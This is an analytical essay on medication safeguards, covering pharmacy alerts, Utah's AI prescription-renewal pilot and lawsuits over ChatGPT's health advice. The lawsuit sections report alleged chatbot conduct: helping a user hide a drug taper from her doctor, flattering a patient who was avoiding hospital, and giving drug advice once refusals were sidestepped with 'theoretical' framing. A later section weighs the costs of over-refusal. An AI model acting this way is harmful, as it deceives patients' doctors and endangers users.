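Part of the trouble is that the software raises too many alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors who prescribe by computer overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible. An alert may concern an interaction the doctor has already allowed for, or an allergy the patient doesn't have.

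Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, tried to separate good overrides from bad ones. They collected 157,483 alerts from outpatient clinics, of which doctors and other prescribers had overridden 52.6%. When reviewers examined a sample of the overrides, they considered 53% appropriate, which leaves 47% inappropriate. Very roughly, then, the share of all alerts that prescribers wrongly dismissed was

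0.526 × 0.47 ≈ 0.25

or one in four. The quality of the decisions varied with the subject. Reviewers agreed with 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts, but with only 12% of those that concerned patients with weak kidneys.

These were prescribers, and pharmacists may do better or worse. But pharmacists face the same difficulty, because one who has already dismissed 30 trivial alerts that day may dismiss the next without reading it.

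### Whether pharmacy staff can recognise a crisis

Pharmacists can check a patient's medication record for drug interactions, but the record won't show whether the patient is in despair. Pharmacy staff meet people at risk of suicide, often after serving them for years, and Washington State has required pharmacists to train in suicide prevention since 2017. Courses such as Pharm-SAVES, a short online programme for American pharmacy staff, teach them to recognise warning signs, ask directly about suicide and refer the person to help.

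Trials of such courses have mostly measured knowledge, confidence and responses to actors or written cases. Staff tend to improve on these measures, which is useful because many people are afraid to ask about suicide, but these improvements could easily fail to reduce overdoses. A trained pharmacist still has to notice something during a two-minute conversation, with other customers listening, and the person at risk may have sent a relative or ordered online. The training is probably worthwhile because it is inexpensive and asking does little harm, but it would be unwise to rely on it to prevent overdoses.

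### A questionnaire before the sale

American law traditionally let manufacturers sell a medicine without a prescription only if ordinary buyers could choose and use it safely from its label. All other medicines needed a prescription. A rule in force since 27 May 2025 adds a route between these two, called a nonprescription drug product with an additional condition for nonprescription use, or ACNU. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024), which regulates American medicines, explains that a company can use this route to sell a medicine without a prescription if it makes buyers complete a further step that ensures they choose it appropriately, use it appropriately, or both.

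The law firm Skadden (2025) cites two examples from the FDA's earlier guidance. In one, the buyer answers questions in a mobile app and can buy the medicine only if the answers show that it suits them. In the other, the buyer watches a video on how to use the medicine and confirms having watched it. The questionnaire is much closer to a pharmacist's check because it can prevent a sale, whereas the video only warns buyers and records that they were warned.

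A company can't use the extra step to make up for a badly written label. Hayes (2025), in *Convergence*, reports advice to manufacturers from Theresa Michele, who directs the FDA's office for nonprescription drugs. They should first write a complete label with all the important warnings from the prescription version; Michele complained that companies often include only the ones they like. They should then improve the label and test whether consumers understand it. A company should propose an extra step only if these studies show that the label isn't enough. The medicine must also meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness. Michele's ideal candidate would need no blood tests, have simple dosing and rarely cause serious side effects, though she conceded that few medicines fit this description.

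The manufacturer is responsible for making the condition work, even if a shop or website handles the sale. It must report failures of the condition to the FDA. If it doesn't implement the condition as approved, the medicine can count as misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. These duties to the regulator don't determine whether an injured buyer could claim compensation.

When the FDA issued the rule in December 2024, it had approved no such product, according to its guide *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product*. In October 2025 a consultant told Hayes that AstraZeneca was, or probably would be, the first company to apply, for its cholesterol medicine rosuvastatin. The company had already tested the idea in the TACTiC trial, which Nissen and colleagues reported in 2024. The 1,196 participants used a web application to find out whether the medicine suited them, and the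 application's first answer matched a clinician's judgement in about 91% of cases. This is encouraging for a medicine people take calmly for years, but it is weak evidence for products someone might buy in pain or in a crisis.

The FDA wrote the rule to make medicines easier to get. It estimates that a buyer who no longer needs to see a doctor would save about $34 a purchase (range $0 to $67). The same design could also make products harder to get, by adding a question to sales that currently have none, such as the Seattle man's order of bromide.

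Someone determined to buy the medicine could restart the questionnaire and change their answers, and a questionnaire can't detect that a customer has been crying. It also assesses the buyer, who may not be the person who takes the medicine. The FDA tells people not to take one of these products without completing the screening step, "even if a family member bought the drug", but no one can enforce this once the medicine is at home.

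### Software that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah let software from Doctronic, an AI company, renew prescriptions in place of doctors. It covers about 190 medicines and can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed. The state allowed this through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that suspends certain rules so companies can test new technology. A patient confirms that they live in Utah, chooses a medicine, answers some questions and pays $4. According to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), the system verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons the medicine might be unsafe, and passes uncertain cases to a human clinician. The renewal then goes to a pharmacy, so a pharmacist still has a chance to catch a mistake.

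The pilot is designed to reduce human review in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes doctors reviewing the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a second phase in which the company checks a 10% sample. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

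In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases, so the second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes:

(97 − 91) ÷ (100 − 91) ≈ 0.67

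The 97% figure is inflated because the AI had two chances to find a doctor who agreed with it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI never asked about a recent fall or a new diagnosis, the doctors could miss it too.

The AI declined to renew the remaining 28%. Doctors thought 31% of these refusals were too cautious, which is nearly 9% of all requests. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment, but it would also remove some of the delays that give a doctor a chance to notice a problem.

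The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, at most about a quarter, according to later figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. That is far below the 72% of early cases in which it recommended renewal, perhaps because many people dropped out or asked for medicines that weren't on the list. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. Doctronic reports no adverse events. By November the state had begun its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians.

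Injuries would be hard to detect in so small a pilot. If a wrong renewal seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious injury in 600 renewals would be

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so the absence of known injuries is compatible with a risk that would matter a lot if millions of people used the service.

### The argument over Utah's pilot

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a 2024 law allowed the state to waive rules temporarily, and that officials vetted each company's safety plan thoroughly. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the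 programme.

The main dispute is over what patient information the software can access. Doctronic relies on a dispensing record, which lists the medicines that pharmacies have supplied. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a full medical record contains much more, such as blood tests, blood pressure, allergies and a doctor's reasons for stopping a medicine. For a patient on an antidepressant, the full record might also include a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which could make that medicine unsuitable.

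The office nevertheless decided not to require access to the full record. It argued that existing practice often falls short of this standard too. Busy clinics approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill from their own records when they can't reach the prescriber. The office added that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and recording the reason if they declined both.

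The comparison with existing practice is only partly fair, because an emergency refill is a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can renew a medicine for up to 90 days and the patient can come back for more. The office concedes that a local pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them. The office also relies on the company having excluded medicines that need routine blood tests, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes a thyroid medicine and a heart failure medicine that do need them. Nonalgorithmic also quotes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in which Jaiswal and colleagues make the general point that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

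In the same memorandum, the office also proposed that Doctronic remove medicines for irregular heartbeat from the list and ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding and planned operations before each refill. It objected to terms of service that denied liability for malpractice and generally capped a claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. State of Utah slides later listed changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug, clearer terms on liability and outside validation of the company's data.

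To prevent deliberate self-harm, the length of the supply matters as well as the choice of medicine. Doctronic's list includes psychiatric medicines. A doctor who sees that a patient's depression has worsened can prescribe a week's supply at a time, which limits how much the patient has at home during a crisis. If software renews the usual 90 days without asking about mood, the patient loses that protection. The software could ask, and some patients might find it easier to tell a machine, but a person would then have to be available to respond.

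Utah is already going further. It has approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns that a small deployment can quickly become a much larger one. In October 2026 the state authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes this as the first such scheme in any state. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state's three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Doctronic's own agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so it will expire in early January 2027 unless the state extends it.

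### What a pharmacist and a chatbot each know

Doctronic is a specialised service with access to dispensing records. Most people who ask an AI about medicines use a general chatbot, which has different information about them than their pharmacist has.

| Information | Local pharmacist | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed medicines | Has a record, though it may miss other pharmacies | Knows what the user mentions or uploads |
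| Medicines bought without a prescription | Often has no record | Knows what the user mentions |
| Age and identity | Can ask for proof | Usually has an estimate of age at best |
| Why the person wants the product | Can ask, but has little time | May learn it from the conversation |
| Mood over several weeks | Sees the person briefly and rarely | May have a long record, if the user confides in it |
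| Tablets already at home | Can estimate from refill dates | Has to ask |

A pharmacist might see an ordinary refill for someone who told a chatbot the day before that they couldn't go on, or a chatbot might give good general advice about a painkiller to someone whose pharmacy record shows why they shouldn't take it. Combining pharmacy records with chatbot conversations would catch some of these cases.

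In the United States, patients can generally obtain their pharmacy records and give them to anyone, including an AI company. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds pharmacies but usually not consumer chatbots, so the records may lose its protection once a chatbot company receives them. HIPAA also allows a pharmacy to disclose information without consent to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but that exception would not justify a permanent data feed. Chatbot companies are bound by their own privacy promises and by various state laws, some of which require consent before a company shares health information. European law generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for handling such information.

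Automatic sharing with pharmacies would be a bad idea, even in the many cases where consent makes it lawful. People confide in chatbots partly because nobody they know will find out, and in a small town the pharmacist may be a neighbour. If a remark about suicide could appear on the local pharmacy's screen, many people would stop making such remarks, and the model would lose its best chance to respond. Most alerts would probably concern people in no danger, and pharmacists already get more alerts than they can read.

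Letting the user carry the information would be safer. When someone describes a plan to take a new product, a model could offer a short note listing the product, its intended use and their other medicines, which they could show to a pharmacist or delete. The pharmacist would get the facts that a hurried conversation tends to miss, without seeing the rest of the chat. A note reading "sodium bromide, to use instead of table salt" would have alarmed almost any pharmacist, but it could have helped the man in Seattle only if he had a reason to visit one.

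## Harms that no shop or pharmacist sees

A pharmacist can question only the people who come to the counter. A safeguard's coverage is the share of harmful cases it could affect. Suppose 100 people injure themselves after following a chatbot's advice, and 40 of them bought something from a shop along the way. A check at the till would cover 40% of these cases. If it stopped half of those, it would prevent 20 injuries, and even a perfect check could prevent only 40.

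Coverage also depends on when the check happens. Many of the Oxford patients who overdosed on paracetamol already had the tablets at home for pain relief, so a cashier would probably have found no plan to overdose when they bought them.

Some harms involve no purchase. A patient can stop taking a prescribed medicine, or put off seeing a doctor until a treatable illness has become dangerous. Other people do buy something, but from a dealer who checks nothing or a shop that sells supplements without asking questions. There seem to be no reliable figures on how common each of these is among people who act on a chatbot's advice. Three lawsuits against OpenAI describe who else was around and what they knew, but the courts have not yet tested the claims, and much of the evidence comes from messages that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected.

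### A seizure medicine stopped in secret

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy. In October 2026 her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, helped her stop her seizure medicine and hide this from her doctors. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes her isolation. Her seizures had worsened around 2021, and she spent most of her time at home for fear of having one in public. By 2025 she was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, which she said she saw as a friend.

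In November 2025 Amazon told her it was cutting her job. She worried that the medicine affected her speech and that this would count against her in interviews. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan in mid-January to taper off the medicine. They say it advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment on 29 January. She declined a blood test that would have shown how much of the medicine she was taking, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her for declining.

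She soon described confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her earlier seizures. Colliander (2026) reports in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* that ChatGPT explained these as her brain adjusting. *The New York Times*, which reviewed more than 270,000 of her messages, counted at least 158 times when she expressed worry. On 11 February she asked about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT replied that it wasn't dangerous. She died about a day later.

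The medical examiner gave the cause of her death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Harrison Dupré writes that she died of a seizure, which is more definite than that finding. The level of medicine in her blood was well below the laboratory's stated range, so she had almost certainly cut down. That makes her parents' account more plausible but doesn't prove that cutting down killed her, because SUDEP can also happen to people who take their medicine as prescribed.

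| Who might have intervened | What they could see | How good a chance |
|---|---|---|
| A shop | Nothing, as she was stopping a medicine she already had | None |
| Her pharmacist | A late refill at most | Poor, because someone who takes less runs out later, and she died within four weeks |
| The doctor on 29 January | Her condition that day, and her refusal of a blood test | The best available, although she had allegedly decided to say nothing |
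| Her parents | How she sounded on the phone | Slight, unless she told them about the medicine |
| Colleagues | Very little, since she was mostly at home | Very poor |
| An ambulance crew | Nothing until somebody called | Poor, because ChatGPT allegedly kept reassuring her |

The doctor could have asked directly whether she had changed her dose. Some patients will answer honestly if the question sounds routine. But patients decline blood tests for many reasons, and a doctor can't assume that everyone who refuses is hiding something. Her parents were close to her, and The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes a heated call with her father in early February that suddenly went silent. If he had known about the medicine, he might have suspected a seizure.

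OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking", pointed out that she had used an older version of ChatGPT, and told *The New York Times* that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. That matters to anyone using ChatGPT now, but it is a weaker answer about January 2026, when OpenAI had been offering newer models for months. It had removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it after paying users complained. It finally retired the model on 13 February 2026, about a day after she died. No pharmacist or doctor could have withdrawn it. A developer can remove a model from every user's account on the same day, whereas old stock of a banned pesticide can stay in farmers' sheds for years.

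### Drug advice after an early refusal

Sam Nelson was the user who wrote in November 2023 that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, after ChatGPT had refused to advise him. He died of an accidental overdose of several substances in May 2025, aged 19. (In the United States, Poison Control gives free advice about overdoses on 1-800-222-1222. If somebody has collapsed or has trouble breathing, call 911.)

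His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but that an updated model began coaching him in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) adds that they partly blame OpenAI's instructions to its models, which then favoured informing people about subjects such as drug use without trying to change their minds.

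Another possible reason, based on the chat logs that SFGATE reviewed, is that Sam learned to get past refusals by presenting his questions as theoretical or ordering the chatbot not to dodge them. In February 2025, the chatbot told him that a combination was unsafe, then gave him specific advice after he made the amount sound smaller. The effects of the new model and his persistence are hard to separate, and a developer would have to deal with both.

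Accounts also differ on whether ChatGPT warned him. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a lawyer for the family says it recommended a dangerous combination without "even the most basic warning" that this could be fatal. The logs show that on the night he died, ChatGPT told him the combination was dangerous and that he should avoid it if he had taken another substance, which the toxicology report later found in his blood. But the same reply suggested that one of the drugs might help him feel better. Someone who feels sick at midnight could easily remember only the suggestion. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never have made that suggestion, and that AI doesn't ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

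| Who might have intervened | What they could see | How good a chance |
|---|---|---|
| The seller of the herbal painkiller | A customer buying a product on open sale | Slight, because the seller couldn't know what else he took |
| The supplier of a prescription medicine he took | A prescription, if the supplier was a pharmacy | Some at a pharmacy, but none if he bought it illegally |
| A friend, two weeks earlier | An overdose in progress | Good |
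| His mother | The drug and alcohol use that he told her about that month | Good, and she acted on it |
| The clinic, the day before he died | His answers to a health screening | Fair |
| His family, that night | A student up late playing video games | Poor |

ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* notes that the herbal product is a supplement sold as an energy booster, so a shop had little reason to stop him. An age check or a notice on the packet might have made him hesitate, but he already knew there was a risk.

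The friend had a better opportunity. On 17 May 2025 the friend typed into Sam's account that he had taken a very large overdose the night before. ChatGPT replied that this was a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help, which SFGATE considers a textbook answer. Over the next ten hours, however, its answers became more permissive. When Sam asked it to leave out the dangers because he didn't want to worry, it mostly did. If he had gone to hospital that day, he might have seen a doctor almost two weeks before he went to the clinic.

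The clinic gave him a phone number to book a psychiatric appointment, and he died before calling it. Staff could have booked the appointment before he left and asked whether he had drugs at home. Both steps seem realistic, although few clinics can offer a psychiatrist the same day.

His mother told CBS News that she knew he used ChatGPT for homework but didn't know he asked it for drug advice (CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*). According to PPC Land, his parents allege that ChatGPT stored a note about his severe substance use disorder in June 2024, about eleven months before he confided in her. If so, OpenAI's system had a record of the disorder long before anyone who could have taken him to a doctor knew about it.

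OpenAI replied that Sam had used a version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* also quotes the company saying that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide people to real-world help. Sam apparently trusted ChatGPT's answers. His parents say he once told his mother that it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet.

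### When people nearby did speak up

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, survived large blood clots in both lungs. In June 2025 he had several dizzy spells, one so severe that he had to abandon a sermon. Church staff called an ambulance, and the crew examined him and told him he seemed stable. He then spent weeks mostly in a recliner. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged this and told him his condition wasn't yet serious. On 13 July he was rushed to hospital with the clots. His doctors attributed them to his lack of movement and thought that smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms, in which case a hospital might have found them sooner.

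Winters bought nothing dangerous, and people around him could see that he was ill. Members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. When he mentioned the church members, ChatGPT allegedly told him that he was doing something "incredibly brave" that most people didn't understand. After the clots, when his wife wanted him to go to a rehabilitation programme, it allegedly replied that her opinion might not be safe for him.

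Wan allegedly kept her plan from people who could have helped her. People gave Winters the right advice, but the chatbot allegedly argued against it. His lawyers chose the messages in the complaint, though, and he had other reasons to stay at home. Doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for years, and the ambulance crew's assessment must have reassured him. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Winters had access to professionals but allegedly came to trust them less than ChatGPT.

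### When software does the shopping

AI could also reduce coverage when people do buy something. A shopping agent is an AI system that finds a product, chooses a seller and places the order for the user. The user might see only a one-line summary and a price before the parcel arrives, and miss the shelf notice or question from shop staff that they might have encountered in person.

If an AI agent did the buying, the seller's questions would go to the agent instead of the person. If a shop asked what a chemical was for, the agent could make a reasonable guess and continue with the purchase. The screening questionnaires that the FDA now allows for some nonprescription medicines would be of little use if an agent filled them in from memory. Small packs help partly because buying more takes another trip to the shop, and an agent that reorders a product whenever it runs low would remove that trip.

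When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, its rules for merchants excluded prescription-only medicines, age-restricted goods such as alcohol and nicotine, weapons, and harmful or dangerous materials. Merchants had to keep these products out of their listings, and OpenAI could remove a product or ban a seller that broke the rules. The shop still made the sale and could decline an order. OpenAI had also launched a more general agent in July 2025 that could use ordinary websites but had to ask the user to confirm before it bought anything. Companies revise these systems often, so the details may have changed.

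The merchant therefore did most of the product checks, and the user did the final one. Neither would have helped the man in Seattle much. A merchant selling sodium bromide for cleaning might not have classed it as a dangerous material, and the man would have confirmed the order because he thought he was buying a salt substitute. The published list also didn't name over-the-counter medicines or dietary supplements.

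But an agent could prevent some mistakes that a shop can't, because it may have both the user's question and the order. If a user had discussed a low-chloride diet with an agent and then told it to buy sodium bromide, the agent could pause the order and warn them. Developers would have to design agents to compare orders with the earlier conversation, but only for products that are dangerous to swallow, so most shoppers would never notice the check. It would miss people who conceal their purpose or ask one company's chatbot and buy through another's. It also wouldn't have helped Wan or Winters, because there was no order to check.

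### How much more a developer should do

The absence of other safeguards doesn't make a model better at recognising danger, even though it seems to leave the AI developer with most of the responsibility for preventing harm. Wan's case is the best argument for giving the developer that responsibility, because she allegedly told ChatGPT about her symptoms repeatedly while her doctor knew nothing of the plan.

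The number of users makes recognition difficult. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* cites OpenAI data showing that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users ask a health question each week, or roughly 200 million people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 100,000 of them is about to do something seriously dangerous. That is 2,000 people. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce

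0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 correct alarms

0.01 × 199,998,000 ≈ 2,000,000 false alarms

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people flagged would be in danger. If OpenAI responded to every flag by ending the conversation or calling a relative, it would do a lot of harm to people who had only asked about a rash.

This objection is strong against dramatic responses but weak in these three cases. Wan allegedly said that she was stopping a seizure medicine, Sam said what he had taken, and Winters described being unable to walk to the bathroom, so a model didn't need subtle clues to find them among 200 million people. A false alarm also does little harm when the response is a warning or another question.

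A blanket refusal would not have been safe either. The American label for Wan's medicine warns that stopping it abruptly can make seizures more frequent, so someone who gets no help and stops anyway could be in more danger. A good answer would have told her that changing the medicine without her doctor could bring on seizures, acknowledged that her trouble with speech was a real problem, and offered to help her raise it with the doctor. ChatGPT could have drafted that message. Harrison Dupré reports that Wan had already used it to write to her doctor asking for a lower dose of an antidepressant.

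People who use drugs also need honest information. In *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*, Virdi quotes drug educator Rhana Hashemi, who argues that young people look elsewhere when institutions don't offer them credible information. But Virdi's interviewees weren't asking for chatbots that plan a user's drug taking. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who founded a harm-reduction group, says it's a misconception that harm-reduction workers can safely give dosing advice, and thinks company and friendship do more to save lives. Joshua White, who founded a support line for people using psychedelics, adds that the research doesn't exist for many substances, so a confident answer may have no evidence behind it.

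Sam's parents want the court to order OpenAI to make its model always refuse questions about illicit drugs and automatically end conversations in a medical crisis. The refusals would probably have blocked much of the advice he allegedly received, along with the safety information he said he was looking for. Ending conversations seems a worse idea, because on 17 May the friend needed to hear that Sam's life was in danger, and might then have needed to know what to do until an ambulance came. A better rule would have the model keep urging emergency help and refuse to discuss further drug use until the danger had passed.

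According to Colliander, Wan's parents complain that OpenAI's rules firmly forbid its models to reproduce copyrighted text but leave the limits on medical advice as a default that users can negotiate away. Making every limit on medical advice unbreakable would be a mistake, because doctors and nurses use these models too. A much narrower rule could be firm with little downside. A model should not help patients deceive their doctors about a treatment they have changed, or talk seriously ill people out of getting care. It could follow that rule without guessing anyone's intentions.

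Patients could still decline a blood test, ask for a second opinion or keep an illness from their family. The model would only have to tell them truthfully what the doctor would miss as a result. It could also ask whether anyone else knew about the plan. If Wan had answered that truthfully in January, ChatGPT could have urged her to tell the doctor she was about to see.

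## How much each step prevents, and what it costs everyone else

A rule against helping patients deceive their doctors would barely affect other users, but most safeguards inconvenience or harm someone. A refusal that keeps a dangerous detail from one person can also keep useful information from a hundred others, and a purchase limit makes people with ordinary headaches return to the shop more often. A fair comparison has to count the injuries a safeguard causes as well as those it prevents.

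The counterfactual effect of a safeguard is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to malicious misuse by estimating the risk with a safeguarded AI assistant available and subtracting the risk that existed already. A chatbot that refuses 1,000 dangerous questions prevents fewer than 1,000 injuries, because most of the people who asked would have come to no harm, and some of the rest will go ahead without the answer or find it elsewhere.

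### A worked example

The number of injuries a safeguard averts is

*N* × *r* × *a* × *c* × *e*

*N* is the number of people who ask a question, and *r* is the share of them who are at risk. Of the people at risk, *a* is the share who would be injured if nobody intervened. The safeguard's coverage, *c*, is the share of those people it reaches. Of the people it reaches, *e* is the share who stop and don't turn to something else.

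The number of injuries it causes is

*N* × (1 − *r*) × *f* × *h*

where *f* is the share of everybody else whom the safeguard denies an answer, and *h* is the chance that going without the answer injures them. For example, someone with toothache may take too much because nobody told them the limit on the label.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a painkiller. If 1% are at risk and, without any safeguard, 10% of those would injure themselves, there will be 100 injuries. Let *h* be 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

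A model that refuses everyone reaches all 100 cases. If 30% of these people stop for good, it averts

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.3 = 30 injuries

It also denies an answer to the other 99,000 people, which causes

100,000 × 0.99 × 1 × 0.0005 ≈ 50 injuries

A more selective model refuses only when it detects signs of risk. Suppose it detects 60% of the dangerous cases and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else. A purchase limit might affect the 60% who would have to buy the product, and stop 27% of them.

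| Measure | Injuries averted | Injuries caused | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing everyone | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Refusing only on signs of risk | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Purchase limit | 16 | None from a missing answer | 16 |

Refusing everyone prevents the most injuries, but it is still the worst of these policies because 99 in 100 people were never at risk. The harm grows with the number of users. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, from October 2026, cites OpenAI's figure that tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health each day. If ten million people asked the painkiller question, refusing them all would prevent 3,000 injuries and cause about 5,000.

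The table understates the benefit of the purchase limit, which also protects people who never asked a chatbot anything. If another 100 such people were about to injure themselves with the same product, and the same percentages applied, the limit would prevent 16 more injuries. The table also leaves out the buyers who will have to make an extra trip, and the few who can't and will go without pain relief.

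### Which numbers change the ranking

The most important number to get right is *h*, the chance that a missing answer hurts someone. Refusing everyone would do more good than harm if *h* were below about 0.03% (one in 3,300), and would do better than selective refusal if *h* were below about 0.012% (one in 8,000). Hardly anyone needs self-harm instructions to stay safe, so *h* is close to zero for requests for them, and a flat refusal to give the details makes sense. *h* must be much higher for a question about the limit on a packet.

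With everything else unchanged, refusing everyone becomes the better policy once more than about 4% of the people asking are at risk. The share is probably far higher among people who ask about tablets and add "nobody would miss me", so a few words in a message can change which policy is better.

The formulas count a death and a stomach ache as one injury each. If the injuries prevented were more than about four times as serious as those caused, refusing everyone would again be better than selective refusal. This is a reason to treat questions about suicide more strictly than questions about supplements, even where the numbers of injuries look similar.

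Selective refusal and the purchase limit are too close to rank in this example. They would tie if the model recognised 57% of the dangerous cases instead of 60%, or if it wrongly refused about 4% of other people instead of 2%.

The formulas also favour refusal by assuming that it would not harm the 900 people, out of the 1,000 at risk, who would otherwise have come to no harm. Some of them may have been about to follow careful advice. Selective refusal would reach about 540 of them. If 2% of those people guessed an amount and got it wrong, that would add 11 injuries and cut the net benefit from 17 to about 6. Sam Nelson's reply to a refusal in 2023 suggests that this is a real possibility.

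Safe completion might do better than any policy in the table. Suppose the model gave everybody the limit on the label and advice about whom to ring, and left out only what larger amounts do. The other 99,000 people would lose very little, so *h* might fall to 0.005%. If leaving out that detail still prevented 30% of the injuries, the policy would avert 30 and cause about 5. But *h* would be higher for people who will take drugs anyway.

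### What happens to people who get no answer

Nobody has measured *h* for a chatbot, but something close to an experiment took place in a California county when a poison advice line electronically blocked calls from the public for a time. Callers who thought they had an emergency could ring 911, whose staff could still reach the poison centre. *The costs and outcomes of restricting public access to poison control centers* (1998) compared 270 people who had tried to ring about a child during the block with 279 who rang after it ended.

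When callers were blocked, 14% of cases were treated in the wrong place, such as a hospital when home would have done, compared with 2% when callers got through. 14% of the blocked callers never got any professional advice, and two-thirds of those cases involved a possibly toxic substance. Each blocked call also cost society an average of $10.89 extra, at the prices of the time.

Most blocked callers found advice elsewhere, so substitution reduces both the harm and the benefit of a refusal. But these parents had a number to ring and a child who might have been poisoned. Someone who gets a curt refusal from a chatbot may not know that poison lines exist. The researchers also looked at outcomes that callers reported, but their main measure was whether people got treatment in the right place, which can't be used to set a value for *h*.

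University of Utah Health's *New RAND Study Shows US Poison Centers Save Nation Billions Each Year* (2026) reports a newer estimate that also shows savings, and attributes them partly to fewer emergency visits, shorter hospital stays and a lower risk of death. The university runs a poison centre and so has an interest in the result, but it is easy to believe that a quick answer keeps many people safely at home. Despite the savings, funding for the centres fell by 8% in real terms between 2011 and 2024. A chatbot that redirects people to a poison line depends on the line having staff to answer calls.

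### Whether information changes outcomes

The case for refusing rests on *e*. If people who can't get a detail from a chatbot find it elsewhere, or hurt themselves in another way, a refusal achieves little. Researchers have studied this question for decades with books, newspapers and websites. (Anyone with suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada.)

In 1993, Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues examined deaths in New York City in the year after a suicide manual was published. Deaths by one method the book recommended rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* also found more deaths by the book's methods and no change in the total, though it could not prove the book was responsible.

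The simplest explanation is that the manual changed how some people died without changing how many. In that case *e* is about zero, and keeping the book off the shelves would have saved nobody. But small effects can't be detected in overall rates. If a city had 600 suicides a year, the total would vary by up to about 50 in either direction by chance, so twenty additional deaths would be too few to detect. A hundred would be too few to detect in a national total of tens of thousands.

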